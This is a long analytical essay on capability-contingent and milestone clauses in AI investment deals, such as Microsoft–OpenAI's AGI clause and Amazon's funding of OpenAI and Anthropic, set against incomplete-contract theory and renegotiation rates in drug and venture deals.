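If the reports are right, the milestone had little effect. It set a deadline for Amazon's payment but didn't stop Amazon from paying earlier, so Amazon could make it irrelevant by paying first. This was close to a waiver, except that Amazon didn't need to waive anything and neither company had to reopen the contract. Microsoft had no comparable way out of the AGI clause. It could not avoid the effects of a declaration by OpenAI's board through payment alone, so it had to negotiate.

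### Triggers that can be counted

Amazon's other big AI investment has a much simpler trigger, the delivery of computing capacity. In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Amazon (2026) disclosed that it had agreed to make up to $20 billion available to Anthropic, the developer of Claude. None of it was available at the start, but amounts become available as Amazon delivers capacity under the companies' cloud contract, and Anthropic can then draw on them when it likes. In return, Amazon receives convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares) or, once Anthropic has listed, ordinary shares. The arrangement expires 30 months after a listing or similar event.

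This contract depends on capacity, which is physical equipment that both companies can measure, so nobody has to judge how intelligent a model is. The companies could still disagree about whether machines count as delivered when they are installed or only when they work reliably, and Amazon has not published the definition. But because the money becomes available in portions, a dispute over one delivery should put only part of the money at risk.

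Amazon controls the trigger and also has to provide the money when it is met. A drug licensee in that position can save money by going slowly. Amazon has less reason to delay because it sells the capacity it delivers, so delay would cost it cloud revenue. Anthropic needs the machines and doesn't have to draw the money if it can raise it more cheaply elsewhere.

It is unclear how much of the facility Anthropic has used. 张 gives totals from Amazon's July filing of up to $33 billion committed to Anthropic and $18 billion already invested. Amazon had invested $8 billion by the end of 2025 and another $5 billion after March 2026, which leaves $5 billion unexplained. Anthropic may have drawn it from the facility after Amazon delivered capacity, or Amazon may have used a separate option to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic's future share sales. Using that option would reduce the facility by the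 same amount.

Amazon's cloud contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic also include obligations about the performance of Amazon's own chips. Chip performance is much easier to test than general intelligence, because engineers can run an agreed workload and record its speed and cost. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, claimed on CNBC that the chips offered 30 to 40% better price performance. Amazon has not disclosed what happens if the chips fall short of the contracts' requirements.

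The parties can also keep the stakes of a condition small. On 13 April 2026 Amazon agreed to buy Globalstar, a satellite company, for about $10.9 billion. If Globalstar misses operational milestones, the price falls by at most $110 million, or roughly 1%. This isn't an AI deal, but it has the same buyer in the same spring, and a dispute over those milestones would hardly be worth the legal fees. The purchase does also have an all-or-nothing condition, since it cannot close until Globalstar has replaced certain satellites.

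Countable triggers work partly because they don't depend on the question the AGI clause was meant to settle. Amazon's facility ties finance to data centre construction. It does not set out what either company may do if Anthropic's next model can replace most office workers. The number of gigawatts built would be a poor proxy for that ability, since developers also improve models by finding better methods. Drafters who want a contract to respond to capability can copy the gradual release of money, but they still need a way to measure capability.

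### Instalments without a known condition

Nvidia and SoftBank each invested $30 billion in the same OpenAI funding round. Reuters reported beforehand that each planned to pay in three instalments. In its account of the completed round, Bloomberg described only Amazon's $35 billion as contingent, just under a third of the $110 billion that OpenAI first announced.

Instalments due on fixed dates would spread the investors' exposure without anyone having to make a decision. But the dates may not be the only condition. When a CNBC interviewer asked Altman whether other investors in the round had terms like Amazon's, he talked about the merits of going public.

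### The deals compared

| Deal | Trigger | Who decides | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI, 2019 to October 2025 | AGI | OpenAI's board | Rewritten; no declaration |
| Microsoft–OpenAI, October 2025 to April 2026 | AGI | OpenAI, then an expert panel | Removed; no declaration |
| Amazon–OpenAI, February 2026 | Undisclosed milestones, reportedly technological | OpenAI gives notice; any outside check is undisclosed | Amazon paid in full by 31 July 2026, reportedly before OpenAI met them |
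| Amazon–OpenAI, same letter | US listing | OpenAI, by notice and a public S-1 | Amazon paid before any listing |
| Amazon–Anthropic, April 2026 | Delivery of computing capacity | Undisclosed | Still running; amount drawn unclear |
| Nvidia–OpenAI and SoftBank–OpenAI, 2026 | None reported; three instalments planned | Nobody, if only dates matter | $30 billion from each |

A failure rate calculated from this table would be misleading. Only the Microsoft contracts certainly had a capability trigger, and the Amazon letter probably did. Every row includes OpenAI or Amazon, so the deals are not independent, and Amazon's need to keep OpenAI as a customer probably influenced two of them. The sample is also skewed towards very large deals, because the public learned the terms mainly from securities filings, leaks and a lawsuit. A smaller developer could have a capability-contingent clause that has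 worked for years without outsiders knowing.

Still, the Amazon letter shows that a vague or secret milestone does not always force the parties to renegotiate. They can leave it alone if one of them is free to make it irrelevant. The Anthropic facility is weaker evidence for countable triggers than it may seem, since it was only a few months old at the last report and nobody had yet had much reason to dispute it. There is also no public sign that anyone in these deals has had to rule on whether a model reached a contractual level of ability, so they offer no evidence about whether the losing side would accept such a ruling.

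## Why partners rewrite a clause both once wanted

Microsoft accepted the AGI clause in 2019 and by 2025 reportedly wanted it removed. Economists who study contracts would say that both partners could have been right to want the clause at first and to replace it later. On their account, a contract fixes what each party gets if the two cannot agree on something better afterward. When the trigger comes near, the parties reconsider their options, and if another arrangement would leave both better off than the clause, they have good reason to sign it.

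### Contracts with gaps

Practically all long contracts are what economists call "incomplete", meaning they do not cover everything that might happen. Hart (2001), in *Financial Contracting*, imagines the ideal agreement between IBM and Microsoft in 1980. It would have covered what happened if the internet took off and guarded against Microsoft becoming the dominant supplier of operating systems, but the future was too unclear for anyone to write those terms.

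The AGI clause was incomplete even though Microsoft and OpenAI foresaw AGI and specified what would happen if it arrived. In 2019 they could not know which systems would count as AGI, or that Microsoft's cloud business would depend heavily on OpenAI by the time anyone argued about the clause.

One remedy is to put rules for revising the terms into the contract itself. In *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, Moore and Hart (1988) concluded that such rules are severely limited in how far they can fill the gaps, because the two parties can always rescind the contract and negotiate another. For example, a rule might threaten both sides with large losses if a certain event happens. Once it happens, both would rather scrap the rule than take the losses, and since each knows this in advance, the threat is not very credible. Likewise, if applying a capability-contingent clause would leave the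 two parties less to share than ignoring it, they have a reason to drop it, however carefully their lawyers drafted it.

### A worked example

Suppose a lab licenses its models to an investor under a contract that lets the lab end the licence once a model reaches a stated level of ability. Continuing the licence is worth 100 to the investor. Ending it is worth 60 to the lab, which could then sell the models elsewhere. For simplicity, the investor gets nothing if the licence ends, and the lab gets nothing from a continued licence unless the investor pays extra for it.

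Now suppose a model undisputedly reaches the level. If the two sides don't agree on anything, the lab will end the licence, so the fallback payoffs are 60 for the lab and 0 for the investor. Continuing the licence would produce 100, which is 40 more than the combined fallbacks. Both sides would accept any payment to the lab between 60 and 100. If they split the extra 40 equally, the investor keeps the licence, pays the lab 80 and has 20 left.

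The parties renegotiated the clause away, but the lab collected 80 because of it and would otherwise have collected nothing.

Suppose instead that the parties disagree about whether the model has reached the level. A court is equally likely to side with either of them, and a lawsuit would cost each side 10. The lab's fallback is now half of 60, minus 10, or 20. The investor's is half of 100, minus 10, or 40. The fallbacks still total 60, so an agreement to continue is still worth an extra 40, and each side gets 20 of that. But the lab now ends up with only 40, and the investor with 60.

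So doubt about the trigger has halved the lab's payment without changing what happens to the licence. The lab gets 40, which is its one-half chance of winning times the 80 that a certain trigger would have brought. Legal costs don't affect this payment because they are equal and cancel out. If a lawsuit would instead cost the lab 30 and the investor 10, the lab's payment would fall further, to 30, even though neither side goes to court.

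After winning in court, the lab could sell the investor a continued licence for 80 instead of getting only 60 from its win. That option raises the lab's fallback to 30 and the investor's to 50, so settling early gains them only the 20 they save in legal costs. If they split that gain equally, the lab still gets 40.

So far the licence has always continued, because continuing it is worth more than ending it. Suppose instead that ending it is worth 120 to the lab, perhaps because a rival customer has made a large offer. If the trigger is certain, the investor can offer at most 100 and the lab wants at least 120, so they make no deal and the lab applies the clause as written.

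If the trigger is in doubt, though, the partners still need a new agreement. The lab's fallback is half of 120, less 10, which is 50, and the investor's is still 40. Ending the licence yields 120, which is 30 more than their fallbacks combined. The lab keeps 65 and pays the investor 55 to leave without a dispute.

| Ending is worth | Trigger | Fallback payoffs (lab, investor) | What the parties do | Final payoffs (lab, investor) |
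|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Certain | 60, 0 | Continue; investor pays 80 | 80, 20 |
| 60 | Even chance in court | 20, 40 | Continue; investor pays 40 | 40, 60 |
| 120 | Certain | 120, 0 | Apply the clause | 120, 0 |
| 120 | Even chance in court | 50, 40 | End the licence; lab pays 55 | 65, 55 |

### Who can afford to change the terms

The last row assumes that the lab has 55 to spend. Aghion and Bolton (1992), in *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting*, instead studied an entrepreneur with no initial wealth and a wealthy investor. The investor cares only about money, while the entrepreneur also cares about nonmonetary benefits, such as satisfaction from the work.

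Hart explains their result with numbers. An entrepreneur owns a tenth of a project's cash flows and gets a private benefit worth 100 from keeping it going. If closing the project would save 200, it should close, because the savings exceed the private benefit. But the entrepreneur would get only 20 of the savings and lose the whole 100, so an entrepreneur in control keeps it open. If closing would save only 80, the project should continue, but an investor in control would close it, because the investor ignores the private benefit. The best contract therefore gives control to the investor in the first situation and to the entrepreneur in the second, as long as the investor expects to recover the original investment and a court can tell the situations apart. Vauhkonen (2002), in *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting*, later showed that the main result needs an additional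 condition, so it is better to treat it as a guide than as a rule.

The AGI clause looks much like this design. OpenAI had a mission that its investor did not share to the same degree, and the 2019 contract gave OpenAI control in the event where that mission was supposed to matter most. But the clause did not tie that control to an event that a court could recognise.

Hart adds that the parties can bargain their way out of a bad allocation of control, but more easily when the investor is the one paying. If the entrepreneur is wrongly keeping the project open, the investor can pay between 80 and 180 to have it closed. If the investor is about to close it wrongly, the entrepreneur would have to offer between 72 and 92 to keep it open, and an entrepreneur who needed an investor may not have that much.

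For AI contracts, this suggests that a clause protecting the lab is easier to buy out than one protecting the investor, because the investor is usually the one with cash. A lab can offer its own shares instead, as when OpenAI's 2025 restructuring gave Microsoft an uncapped stake, but it can use each share only once.

Aghion and Tirole (1994), in *The Management of Innovation*, applied similar reasoning to research. A research unit works on an innovation for a customer, and success depends on both the unit's effort and the customer's investment. The parties can't describe the innovation beforehand, so the contract can do little more than assign ownership. Aghion (2016) describes the consequences in *Incitations à innover*, a lecture in French. If the customer owns the innovation, the unit will get nothing for it and makes no effort. If the unit owns it, the two bargain afterwards and each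 takes half the value, so both contribute, but the customer contributes less than it would as owner. Ownership should therefore go to the side whose contribution matters more, but it often doesn't, because a unit without cash can't compensate the customer for giving up ownership.

An AI lab needs both researchers and enormous computing power, so it's hard to say whose contribution matters more, and the answer may change during the contract. The model is more useful on money. If the customer got control because the lab was short of cash, the parties should want to change the terms when the shortage ends.

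Lerner and Tsai (2000), in *Do Equity Financing Cycles Matter?*, found this pattern in 200 agreements that biotechnology firms entered between 1980 and 1995. Agreements that firms signed when outside equity financing was scarce, and that gave most of the control to the larger partner, were significantly less successful than others. The parties were also disproportionately likely to renegotiate them if financial markets improved. Other biotechnology evidence for the model is mixed. Aghion reports that research firms with more capital of their own gave up fewer rights, as expected, but that funders also received a large share of the rights in early-stage projects, where the researchers' effort should matter most. He suggests that either the need for money outweighs everything else or there are too few data.

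Easier financing helps explain why OpenAI renegotiated its cloud terms with Microsoft, but not why it gave up the AGI clause, which had favoured it from the start. OpenAI accepted Microsoft's exclusive cloud rights when it was small, and loosened them once Amazon, SoftBank and others were willing to fund it. Funders that cannot specify the research in advance sometimes protect themselves differently. In biotechnology, Lerner and Malmendier (2008), in *Contractibility and the Design of Research Agreements*, found that such funders used an option to end the project and take over rights to it.

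### What it costs to reopen a contract

In the worked example the parties agree on a payment and carry on as before, but real partners may resent the payment. Hart and Moore (2008) built a theory around that resentment in *Contracts as Reference Points*. They distinguish performance within the letter of a contract, which a court can enforce, from performance within its spirit, which no court can. A judge can find out whether a wedding caterer delivered food, but not whether the cake was as good as it should have been. People are willing to keep to the spirit when they feel they are getting what the contract entitles them to. When they feel short-changed, they hold something back, which Hart and Moore call "shading". A lab that owed its investor access to research methods could shade by handing over every document but making nobody available to explain them.

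In the example with a certain trigger, each side feels entitled to all of the extra 40 that continuing produces. The investor therefore feels it should pay only 60, and the lab feels it should receive 100. At a payment of 80, each feels short by 20. Hart and Moore assume that a party that feels short will shade, which reduces the other side's payoff by some fraction of the shortfall. If the fraction is a quarter, each side reduces the other's payoff by 5, leaving the lab with 75 and the investor with 15. Together they lose a quarter of the gain from renegotiating, but both are still better off than if the lab had ended the licence.

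Reopening one term can also put every other term in question. Suppose the companies' whole relationship, including their cloud contract and revenue sharing, is worth 300 to them if the licence continues and 260 if it ends. If the investor asks to change the licence and each side feels entitled to the full 300, shading costs them a quarter of that, leaving 225. They would do better to leave the contract alone, let the clause take effect and keep the 260. On these assumptions, a clause inside a large and valuable relationship is safer than the same clause on its own, as long as nothing else forces the parties to reopen the contract.

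Hart and Moore think it is more coherent to assume that parties build any price flexibility into the original contract instead of renegotiating later. They point out that courts are suspicious of changes that one side may have forced on the other, and look for an objective reason for the change, such as an extra service. Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their contract twice in six months, which fits this view poorly. But each amendment exchanged new things, such as shares, cloud purchases and the freedom to sell elsewhere, so a court could have found objective reasons for both.

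The evidence for shading comes mainly from laboratory experiments. *Contracts as Reference Points* (Hart, Fehr and Zehnder, 2011) compared rigid contracts with flexible ones that should have performed better under standard economic assumptions. The flexible contracts caused significant shading, and the rigid ones much less. But an earlier paper, *Contracts, Reference Points, and Competition* (Hart, Fehr and Zehnder, 2009), found that a contract does not set people's sense of what they are owed when its terms did not come out of a competitive market. A capability-contingent clause that two companies negotiate privately, with few possible substitutes for either, may well be such a case. If so, both sides may feel entitled to more than the contract gives them even before the trigger comes near.

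### When to expect a rewrite

The more a clause changes the deal on a single event, the more the parties can gain by rewriting it. In the example, keeping the licence alive is worth 40 more than ending it. If the trigger affected only a tenth of the licence, saving that tenth would be worth 4. If the companies expect to spend 10 on lawyers and executives' time, they would reopen the contract to gain 40 but not to gain 4.

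The stakes here are how much one party loses when the clause takes effect, not how much money changes hands. Amazon's $35 billion commitment to OpenAI was a large sum but would not have been a large loss, since Amazon would have received shares in return.

A rewrite is more likely for a different reason when the parties cannot prove whether the trigger has been met. In the example where ending the licence was worth 120, a trigger that had clearly been met needed no new agreement, while a doubtful one led to a lawsuit or a settlement. Doubt also gives the parties a reason to act early, because they can agree on a better test, or drop the test, before either knows who would benefit from the old one.

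Investments after signing raise the value of continuing the partnership. Suppose the investor can spend 25 on data centres that increase the value of the licence from 100 to 140 and are useless without it. The spending is worthwhile for the two parties together because it adds 40 in value. But if the trigger is certain to occur, the investor must share that gain with the lab, whose payment rises from 80 to 100. The investor then gains only 20 from spending 25 and would rather not build. Hart and Moore describe this as the standard problem in the older literature on incomplete contracts, where each side invests too little because the other will share the benefit. An investor who expects this will ask to change the clause before spending. If press reports of the 2023 agreement are right, Microsoft and OpenAI redefined their trigger in the same deal that brought $10 billion of new investment.

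Once the data centres exist, continuing the licence is worth 80 more than ending it, twice the original difference. So parties that would have applied the clause in its first year may prefer to buy it out in its fifth.

New investors can add to the pressure even though they have no say over the clause. Suppose they would pay 15 more for the lab's shares if its licence terms were fixed. If the lab persuades its existing partner to settle the terms now, it can collect that 15 long before any model reaches the trigger and share some of it with the partner. So both companies have a reason to rewrite a clause that neither is about to invoke. OpenAI's preparations for a share listing may be an example.

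The parties may also have something else to trade. In the doubtful-trigger example, the lab received 40. If the lab now also needs the investor's consent to reorganise and would lose 30 without it, the lab's fallback drops from 20 to minus 10, while the investor's stays at 40. An agreement is then worth 70 more than no agreement, and when they split that equally the lab gets 25 instead of 40, even though neither the model nor the test has changed. This was roughly OpenAI's position in 2025, when it needed Microsoft's approval to restructure.

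A clause is also easier to change when the parties are already renegotiating for another reason. If a dispute over cloud sales has reopened the whole contract, as seems to have happened in April 2026, the parties have already taken on most of the resentment and expense, and changing one more term adds little to either.

By 2025 all of these conditions applied to the AGI clause. Its rewriting is therefore easy to explain afterwards, but the case can't show which condition mattered most, or whether a clause would have lasted if only two had applied.

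### Whether renegotiation is a failure

A clause that both parties chose to rewrite has arguably not failed, since they know their own business and either could have refused. Economists would cite the Coase theorem, which Hart states for this setting. If renegotiation works perfectly, the parties reach the efficient outcome whoever holds the decision rights. In the worked example, the licence then continues only if that is worth more than ending it, and the clause only affects who pays whom.

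For many terms between large companies this is right. In April 2026, Microsoft gave up exclusivity and OpenAI gave up the payments Microsoft had been making to it. Both had good lawyers and something to offer in exchange for what they wanted, and there's no reason to think the new terms left either worse off than the old contract would have. A lab that signs a capability-contingent clause to get a better price later, and then gets one, hasn't been cheated either.

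The argument is weaker when the parties wanted the clause to influence what they did before the trigger. Lecture notes from Wharton give an example from lending. An investor cannot see a firm's earnings without an expensive audit, so the contract requires an audit whenever the entrepreneur reports too little to repay the debt. Suppose the debt is 100 and an audit costs 10. The entrepreneur, who has plenty of money, reports too little and offers 90. An audit would recover at most 100 and cost 10, so the investor gains nothing by refusing the offer and skips the audit. That saves the cost of the audit, but the entrepreneur expected this and so had no reason to report honestly. A panel of experts on AGI could likewise fail to influence the companies' earlier conduct if both expected to settle before it met.

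Expecting to renegotiate can strengthen incentives as well as weaken them. The lab in the example gets 60 if it can only end the licence and 80 if it can sell a continuation, so the prospect of renegotiation gives it more reason to reach the trigger. The same prospect weakened the incentives of the investor with the data centres. Whether renegotiation helps or hurts overall depends on whose effort the contract most needs, as in Aghion and Tirole.

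The efficiency argument also leaves out people who are not party to the contract. In the original example, with a certain trigger, continuing is worth 100 and ending is worth 60. Suppose that continuing also costs outsiders 50, perhaps because one company gains too much power over a technology that many others need. Continuing is then worth only 50 in total, against 60 for ending, so the licence ought to end. But neither side counts the outsiders' loss. The investor still gains 100 and the lab still wants at least 60, so they continue as before, with the lab receiving 80 and the investor keeping 20.

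Losses to outsiders change the answer only if they exceed 40, the amount the two parties gain by continuing. A loss of 30 would be a real harm, but continuing would still be better overall. Outsiders can also lose when a clause is applied, since a sudden end to a licence would hurt customers who had built products on the lab's models. Nobody has published an estimate of what the public gained or lost when Microsoft and OpenAI removed the AGI clause, and it isn't obvious whether the net effect was positive or negative.

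In principle, the outsiders in the example could pay the two companies to end the licence. They would lose 50 if it continued, so they could offer 45, and the companies would then share 105 instead of 100. But before the companies finished rewriting the contract, the outsiders would have to find one another, agree on who pays what, and learn its confidential terms.

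## How often milestone terms are rewritten in drug and venture deals

The bargaining model explains why partners might rewrite a conditional term but not how often they do, and there are too few known AI contracts to answer that. There are thousands of drug and venture deals, and researchers have followed some of them after signing. No two groups counted the same thing, and the rate of rewriting ranges from about one in twenty to one in two, depending on whether a study counted replaced contracts, disputes that ended in new terms, or small adjustments made when new investors arrived.

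### Licences and alliances

Almost every drug alliance has a conditional payment that the partners could rewrite. Robinson and Stuart (2007), in *Financial contracting in biotech strategic alliances*, analysed 125 contracts for early-stage research at small biotechnology companies and found that staged investment was ubiquitous. Counting the alliance contracts that were changed therefore gives roughly the number of changed contracts that had staged payments.

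*Changing the Deal* (Edwards, 2017) gives the fullest count, based on the BioSci database of drug deals. Public companies must file contracts that are material to their business with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). By the time of the analysis, they had filed about 3,800 amendments to drug deals since 2005 and more than 600 restated agreements, which replace the whole original text. They had also filed roughly 600 new agreements a year. From these figures, Edwards calculates that the parties eventually restate one agreement in twelve.

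About 300 amendments and 600 new agreements a year works out to one amendment for every two agreements over their whole lives. Edwards mistakenly concludes from this that the average deal is amended once every two years. Some agreements are amended several times, so more than half probably have no amendments on file. The real number of changes is higher than the filed number, because companies don't have to file amendments they consider immaterial, and private companies mostly file nothing.

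About 90% of amendments were to deals less than ten years old, split evenly between deals in their first five years and deals in their next five. Edwards suggests this is because some partners make routine changes soon after signing, such as extending the research term, while others amend the contract only when the project has developed in ways they did not foresee.

BioSci compared the old and new contracts of 40 alliances restated between 2005 and 2012, chosen because it had unredacted copies of both versions, mostly through freedom-of-information requests. Of the 32 alliances between companies, 23 (72%) changed the royalty or profit share and 19 (59%) changed the milestone payments. The permitted uses of the drug, the territory and the sharing of development costs each changed in about a quarter. Royalty and milestone changes were as common for drugs in early trials as for drugs close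 to sale.

Multiplying the two rates suggests that about one filed agreement in twenty is eventually restated with different milestone payments. This rough figure is probably too low, since partners can also change milestones in an ordinary amendment. BioSci also compared the sums payable, so its method would have missed cases where companies redefined the trigger but kept the money the same. Such changes matter to a drafter worried about how a capability is defined.

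The data don't really support Edwards's advice to put less work into conditional provisions and to write flexible deals that negotiators expect to change "early and often". Eleven agreements in twelve were never restated. Edwards did not count changes to the conditional provisions he examined separately, such as a partner's right of first refusal over new products. The parties most often changed the price, and they would still have needed an initial price.

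Lerner and Tsai found that partners were especially likely to renegotiate lopsided agreements from lean years once markets improved, which is more useful for predicting which contracts will change. The version they published with Shane in 2003 also describes how small firms came to sign such agreements. When public markets were weak, small firms appeared to rely more on alliances with large companies and less on money they had raised themselves, and those alliances were more likely to give control to the large company. The small firms had therefore signed partly because they lacked better options, and they had a reason to renegotiate once they had alternatives, whatever had happened to the drug.

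The sample ends in 1995, and biotechnology financing has changed a great deal since. But the finding depends only on a small developer, a large partner and a fluctuating supply of outside money, none of which is unique to the drug industry.

### Acquisitions with milestones

SRS Acquiom, the firm whose dispute figure Freshfields cites, has the best records of what happens to individual milestones. It represents the former shareholders of private companies after a sale, and its work includes pursuing any milestone payments the buyer owes them. Most of these contracts are confidential, so nobody outside the deals has comparable data.

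The *Life Sciences M&A Study* (SRS Acquiom, 2019) covers 227 acquisitions of drug, device and diagnostics companies since 2008. Of these, 163 had an earnout, and 131 of those had closed more than a year earlier and had enough data to study. The parties had a dispute in 40 of the 131 deals (31%) and renegotiated 53% of the disputed deals, which is about 21 deals, or 16% of the 131.

McTigue, Wallen and Morrissey (2023), in *2023 SRS Acquiom Life Sciences M&A Study*, reported disputes in 28% of earnout deals and renegotiation in 56% of the disputed deals, which again comes to 16% of all earnout deals. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because each study adds new deals to the same pool, which starts in 2008, so many of the same acquisitions are in both.

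*2025 Life Sciences M&A Earnout Achievement* (Wallen, 2025) reports that the 2025 edition covered 466 acquisitions, 342 of them with an earnout. BioSpace's *Just 9.5% of Life Sciences M&A Milestones Have Been Paid Since 2008* reports that the dispute rate was back at 31%, that the sums in dispute had more than doubled in two years, and that the "vast majority" of disputes were tied to renegotiation after closing. If that means four disputed deals in five, the share of earnout deals that were renegotiated has risen to about a quarter, but the phrase could also mean that a request to renegotiate started the dispute. An article on JD Supra cites an SRS study in which the parties renegotiated 20% of all milestones, so a renegotiation rate between a sixth and a quarter seems a fair reading of SRS's data.

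SRS Acquiom works for sellers and hears about deals from their side. It counts informal business disagreements as disputes along with lawsuits, and a buyer might not have recorded some of those disagreements. But its published renegotiation rates cover only deals that had a dispute, so the 16% would not include deals where the buyer and former owners agreed to move a deadline without a dispute. The two biases work in opposite directions, and it is hard to say which is larger.

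Most milestones that come due in these deals are missed. In SRS Acquiom's 2025 study, 128 drug acquisitions had 609 milestones due by the middle of that year. Fierce Biotech's *Average biopharma biobucks decline, while upfront deal payments rise* reports that 136 were met (22%), 443 were missed (73%) and 30 were still pending (5%). SRS Acquiom estimates each due date as the date by which the parties would have expected a result when they closed the deal, so the pending milestones are late. The share met was between 31% and 34% in the 2017, 2019 and 2021 editions, and fell to 22% in 2023.

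Milestones are sometimes missed because the buyer stopped the programme for its own reasons, not because the drug failed. The 2019 study counted $2.5 billion in future payments that sellers would lose because buyers had already done this. That is one reason sellers dispute milestones that on paper were clearly missed.

By mid-2019 buyers had paid $986 million of the $4.3 billion in disputed milestones, $786 million of it after a renegotiation. Buyers had paid $4.1 billion on all milestones in the sample, so nearly a quarter of what sellers received had at some point been in dispute. Disputed payments arrived an average of 3.2 years after closing, compared with 2.2 years for undisputed ones. Sellers collected 23% of the disputed money, compared with 31% of all the money due by then. This last comparison is slightly unfair to sellers, because buyers are more likely to contest weak claims and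 some of the disputes were still open.

Buyers and sellers have meanwhile changed what they put in new contracts. According to Fierce Biotech, the average drug deal signed between mid-2019 and mid-2021 offered $683 million in possible milestones and $272 million up front. For deals signed between mid-2023 and mid-2025, the figures were $437 million and $386 million. Milestones fell from roughly 70% of the headline price to a little over half. Negotiators who have seen how few milestones pay out can ask for cash at signing instead, and counts of renegotiated contracts don't include that change.

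Earnouts are becoming more common outside the life sciences. SRS Acquiom's *M&A Earnout and Milestone Trends* (2026) found them in 24% of non-life-sciences acquisitions in 2025, up from 17% between 2014 and 2022, and in 22% of technology acquisitions, up from 14%. These earnouts don't often pay out in full either. In a sample of 100 deals that closed between 2021 and mid-2024, 59% had paid something, but the sellers had received only 21% of the maximum.

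### Venture rounds

Venture contracts often include conditions, but few resemble a capability trigger. Kaplan and Stromberg (2003) collected the contracts for 213 investments in 119 companies, made between December 1986 and April 1999. Some kind of contingent term appeared in 73% of the investments, or 53% excluding routine terms such as founders forfeiting shares if they leave. In 15% of the investments, and 20% of first rounds, investors held back part of the money until the company met a condition.

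Investors usually released the money when the company took a specified action, such as hiring a chief executive or starting to develop a new facility. These conditions appeared in 8.9% of the investments, compared with 4.2% for financial results and 3.3% for other performance, such as completing clinical tests or getting a patent approved. This last category is the nearest to a capability trigger and covers seven investments. One contract in the sample came close to the problem of defining AGI, because it let employees earn shares when the company released a second major version of its product with "significant new functionality".

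Kaplan and Stromberg got their contracts from 14 venture firms that they already knew and think were probably better than average. They write that investors can write "(and presumably enforce)" milestone terms, but they assume the enforcement, because they read only the signed contracts and did not study what the parties did afterwards. An investor who released the money to a company that had missed its target would look the same in their data as one who insisted on the target.

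German data help explain why some investors and founders write milestones when they could negotiate again later. Bienz and Hirsch studied 464 investment rounds in 290 companies between 1991 and 2004 in *The Dynamics of Venture Capital Contracts* (2005). They chose the companies at random from those whose investors had support from KfW, a German development bank. They distinguished milestone financing, in which the investor must pay the next instalment if the company meets a target fixed at the start, from round financing, in which the two sides negotiate each instalment when the company needs it.

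The choice between milestones and open terms depended on who would be stronger when the next instalment came up. Founders who expected to be weak, for instance because other investors were unlikely to want the company, tended to get milestones, which keep the investor from demanding harsher terms later. Founders who expected good alternatives tended to leave the terms open. How much the parties could fix in advance depended on how predictable the product's development was. A milestone is therefore partly protection for the side that expects to be weaker, but it works only if the company meets the target. If the company misses, the investor owes nothing unless the two agree on new terms, and the founder has to negotiate those from a weak position.

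Bienz and Hirsch explain a choice made at signing, so their work gives no rate of rewriting. KfW also supported a young venture market, whose habits may differ from those of large investors today. Milestones are still common in life sciences, the sector that has always used them most. In Cooley's *Q3 2026 Venture Financing Report* (2026), which covers deals the law firm worked on, 13 of 41 life-science financings (31.7%) were split into tranches, up from 7 of 25 (28%) in the previous quarter. With so few deals, the increase could easily be chance.

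The strongest evidence that venture investors leave their contracts alone comes from *Changing the Nexus* (Bengtsson and Sensoy, 2009), which compares 227 contracts from 210 US start-ups with the contract each company signed in its previous funding round. It covers six terms that decide how investors and founders share the proceeds if things go badly, such as the right to be paid first in a sale. All six were identical in 58% of cases, even though 82% of the companies had reported a significant change between rounds, such as a new product, an alliance or a new senior manager. When the contracts were instead paired with those of similar companies, all six terms matched in only 5% of cases, or 14% when the companies had the same lead investor.

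This is good evidence of inertia in what the parties wrote in the new contract, but it doesn't show what happened to the old one. Bengtsson and Sensoy found that earlier investors gave up shares or special rights wholesale in only 6% of cases. They then checked 40 randomly chosen contracts for smaller changes and found them in about half, nearly always to bring the old terms into line with the new. The average gap between rounds in their main sample was 14 months. A drug alliance may go ten years without an amendment, while a first-round venture contract has a roughly even chance of some adjustment when the next investors arrive.

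New investors have good reason to ask earlier investors to reduce their claims. Suppose earlier investors are entitled to the first $20 million from any sale, and the company's value has fallen to $12 million. A new investor could put in $10 million and raise the value to $26 million, which is worth doing. But if the new claim ranks equally with the old ones, there are $30 million of claims on $26 million, and the new investor gets back less than $9 million, so no sensible investor would agree. If the earlier investors cut their claim to $14 million, the newcomer can recover the full $10 million, and they get $14 million instead of $12 million. Letting the newcomer be paid first has much the same effect, and earlier investors did this in 45% of the contracts.

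Consistent with this, both large and small changes were more common when the company's value had not risen and when new investors joined. Most rounds in the sample were at higher valuations, which may be why large changes were so rare. Cooley's recent figures are similar. In the third quarter of 2026, 87.5% of rounds were at a higher valuation than the last, and about 1.8% of its financings were recapitalisations, in which earlier investors typically give up some of their rights.

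The study is a preliminary draft, and it covers only financial terms because the filings did not reliably disclose voting and board rights. It also excludes any round less than six months after the previous one, to keep out instalments of an earlier deal. The best study of how venture contracts change therefore tends to leave out milestone tranches.

### What the counts leave out

None of these rates measures waivers, which may be the most common way for a condition to disappear. SRS Acquiom sorts milestones into paid, pending and missed. If a buyer paid for a trial that had narrowly failed to meet the agreed definition, the milestone would count as paid, as would a tranche that investors released early. Amazon's investment in OpenAI would appear in such a table as a milestone that OpenAI had met. Waivers need only one side's agreement and may leave no new contract to file, so an outsider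 probably couldn't count them without asking the parties.

The table lists the available rates. Averaging them would be a mistake because they have different denominators and cover different lengths of time.

| Source | What the rate measures | Rate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards | Filed drug alliances that the parties restated | About 1 in 12 | Only contracts material to a public company |
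| Edwards | Restated alliances between companies in which milestone payments changed | 19 of 32 | Only contracts available without redactions |
| SRS Acquiom, 2019 | Earnout deals that the parties disputed and renegotiated | About 16% | Sellers' records; no changes without a dispute |
| McTigue and colleagues | The same, four years later | About 16% | Overlaps with the 2019 sample |
| Bengtsson and Sensoy | Venture contracts in which earlier investors gave up shares or rights wholesale | 6% | Leaves out milestone tranches |
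| Bengtsson and Sensoy | First-round venture contracts with smaller changes at the second round | About half | 40 contracts |

### Who gains when the terms change

Partners mostly rewrite financial terms. In the drug alliances, they changed royalties and milestone payments more than twice as often as territory or permitted uses. In two of the 32 cases, the company that had licensed out the drug took over selling it. Novartis, for example, had licensed the schizophrenia drug Fanapt to Vanda but took over selling it in the United States after its approval.

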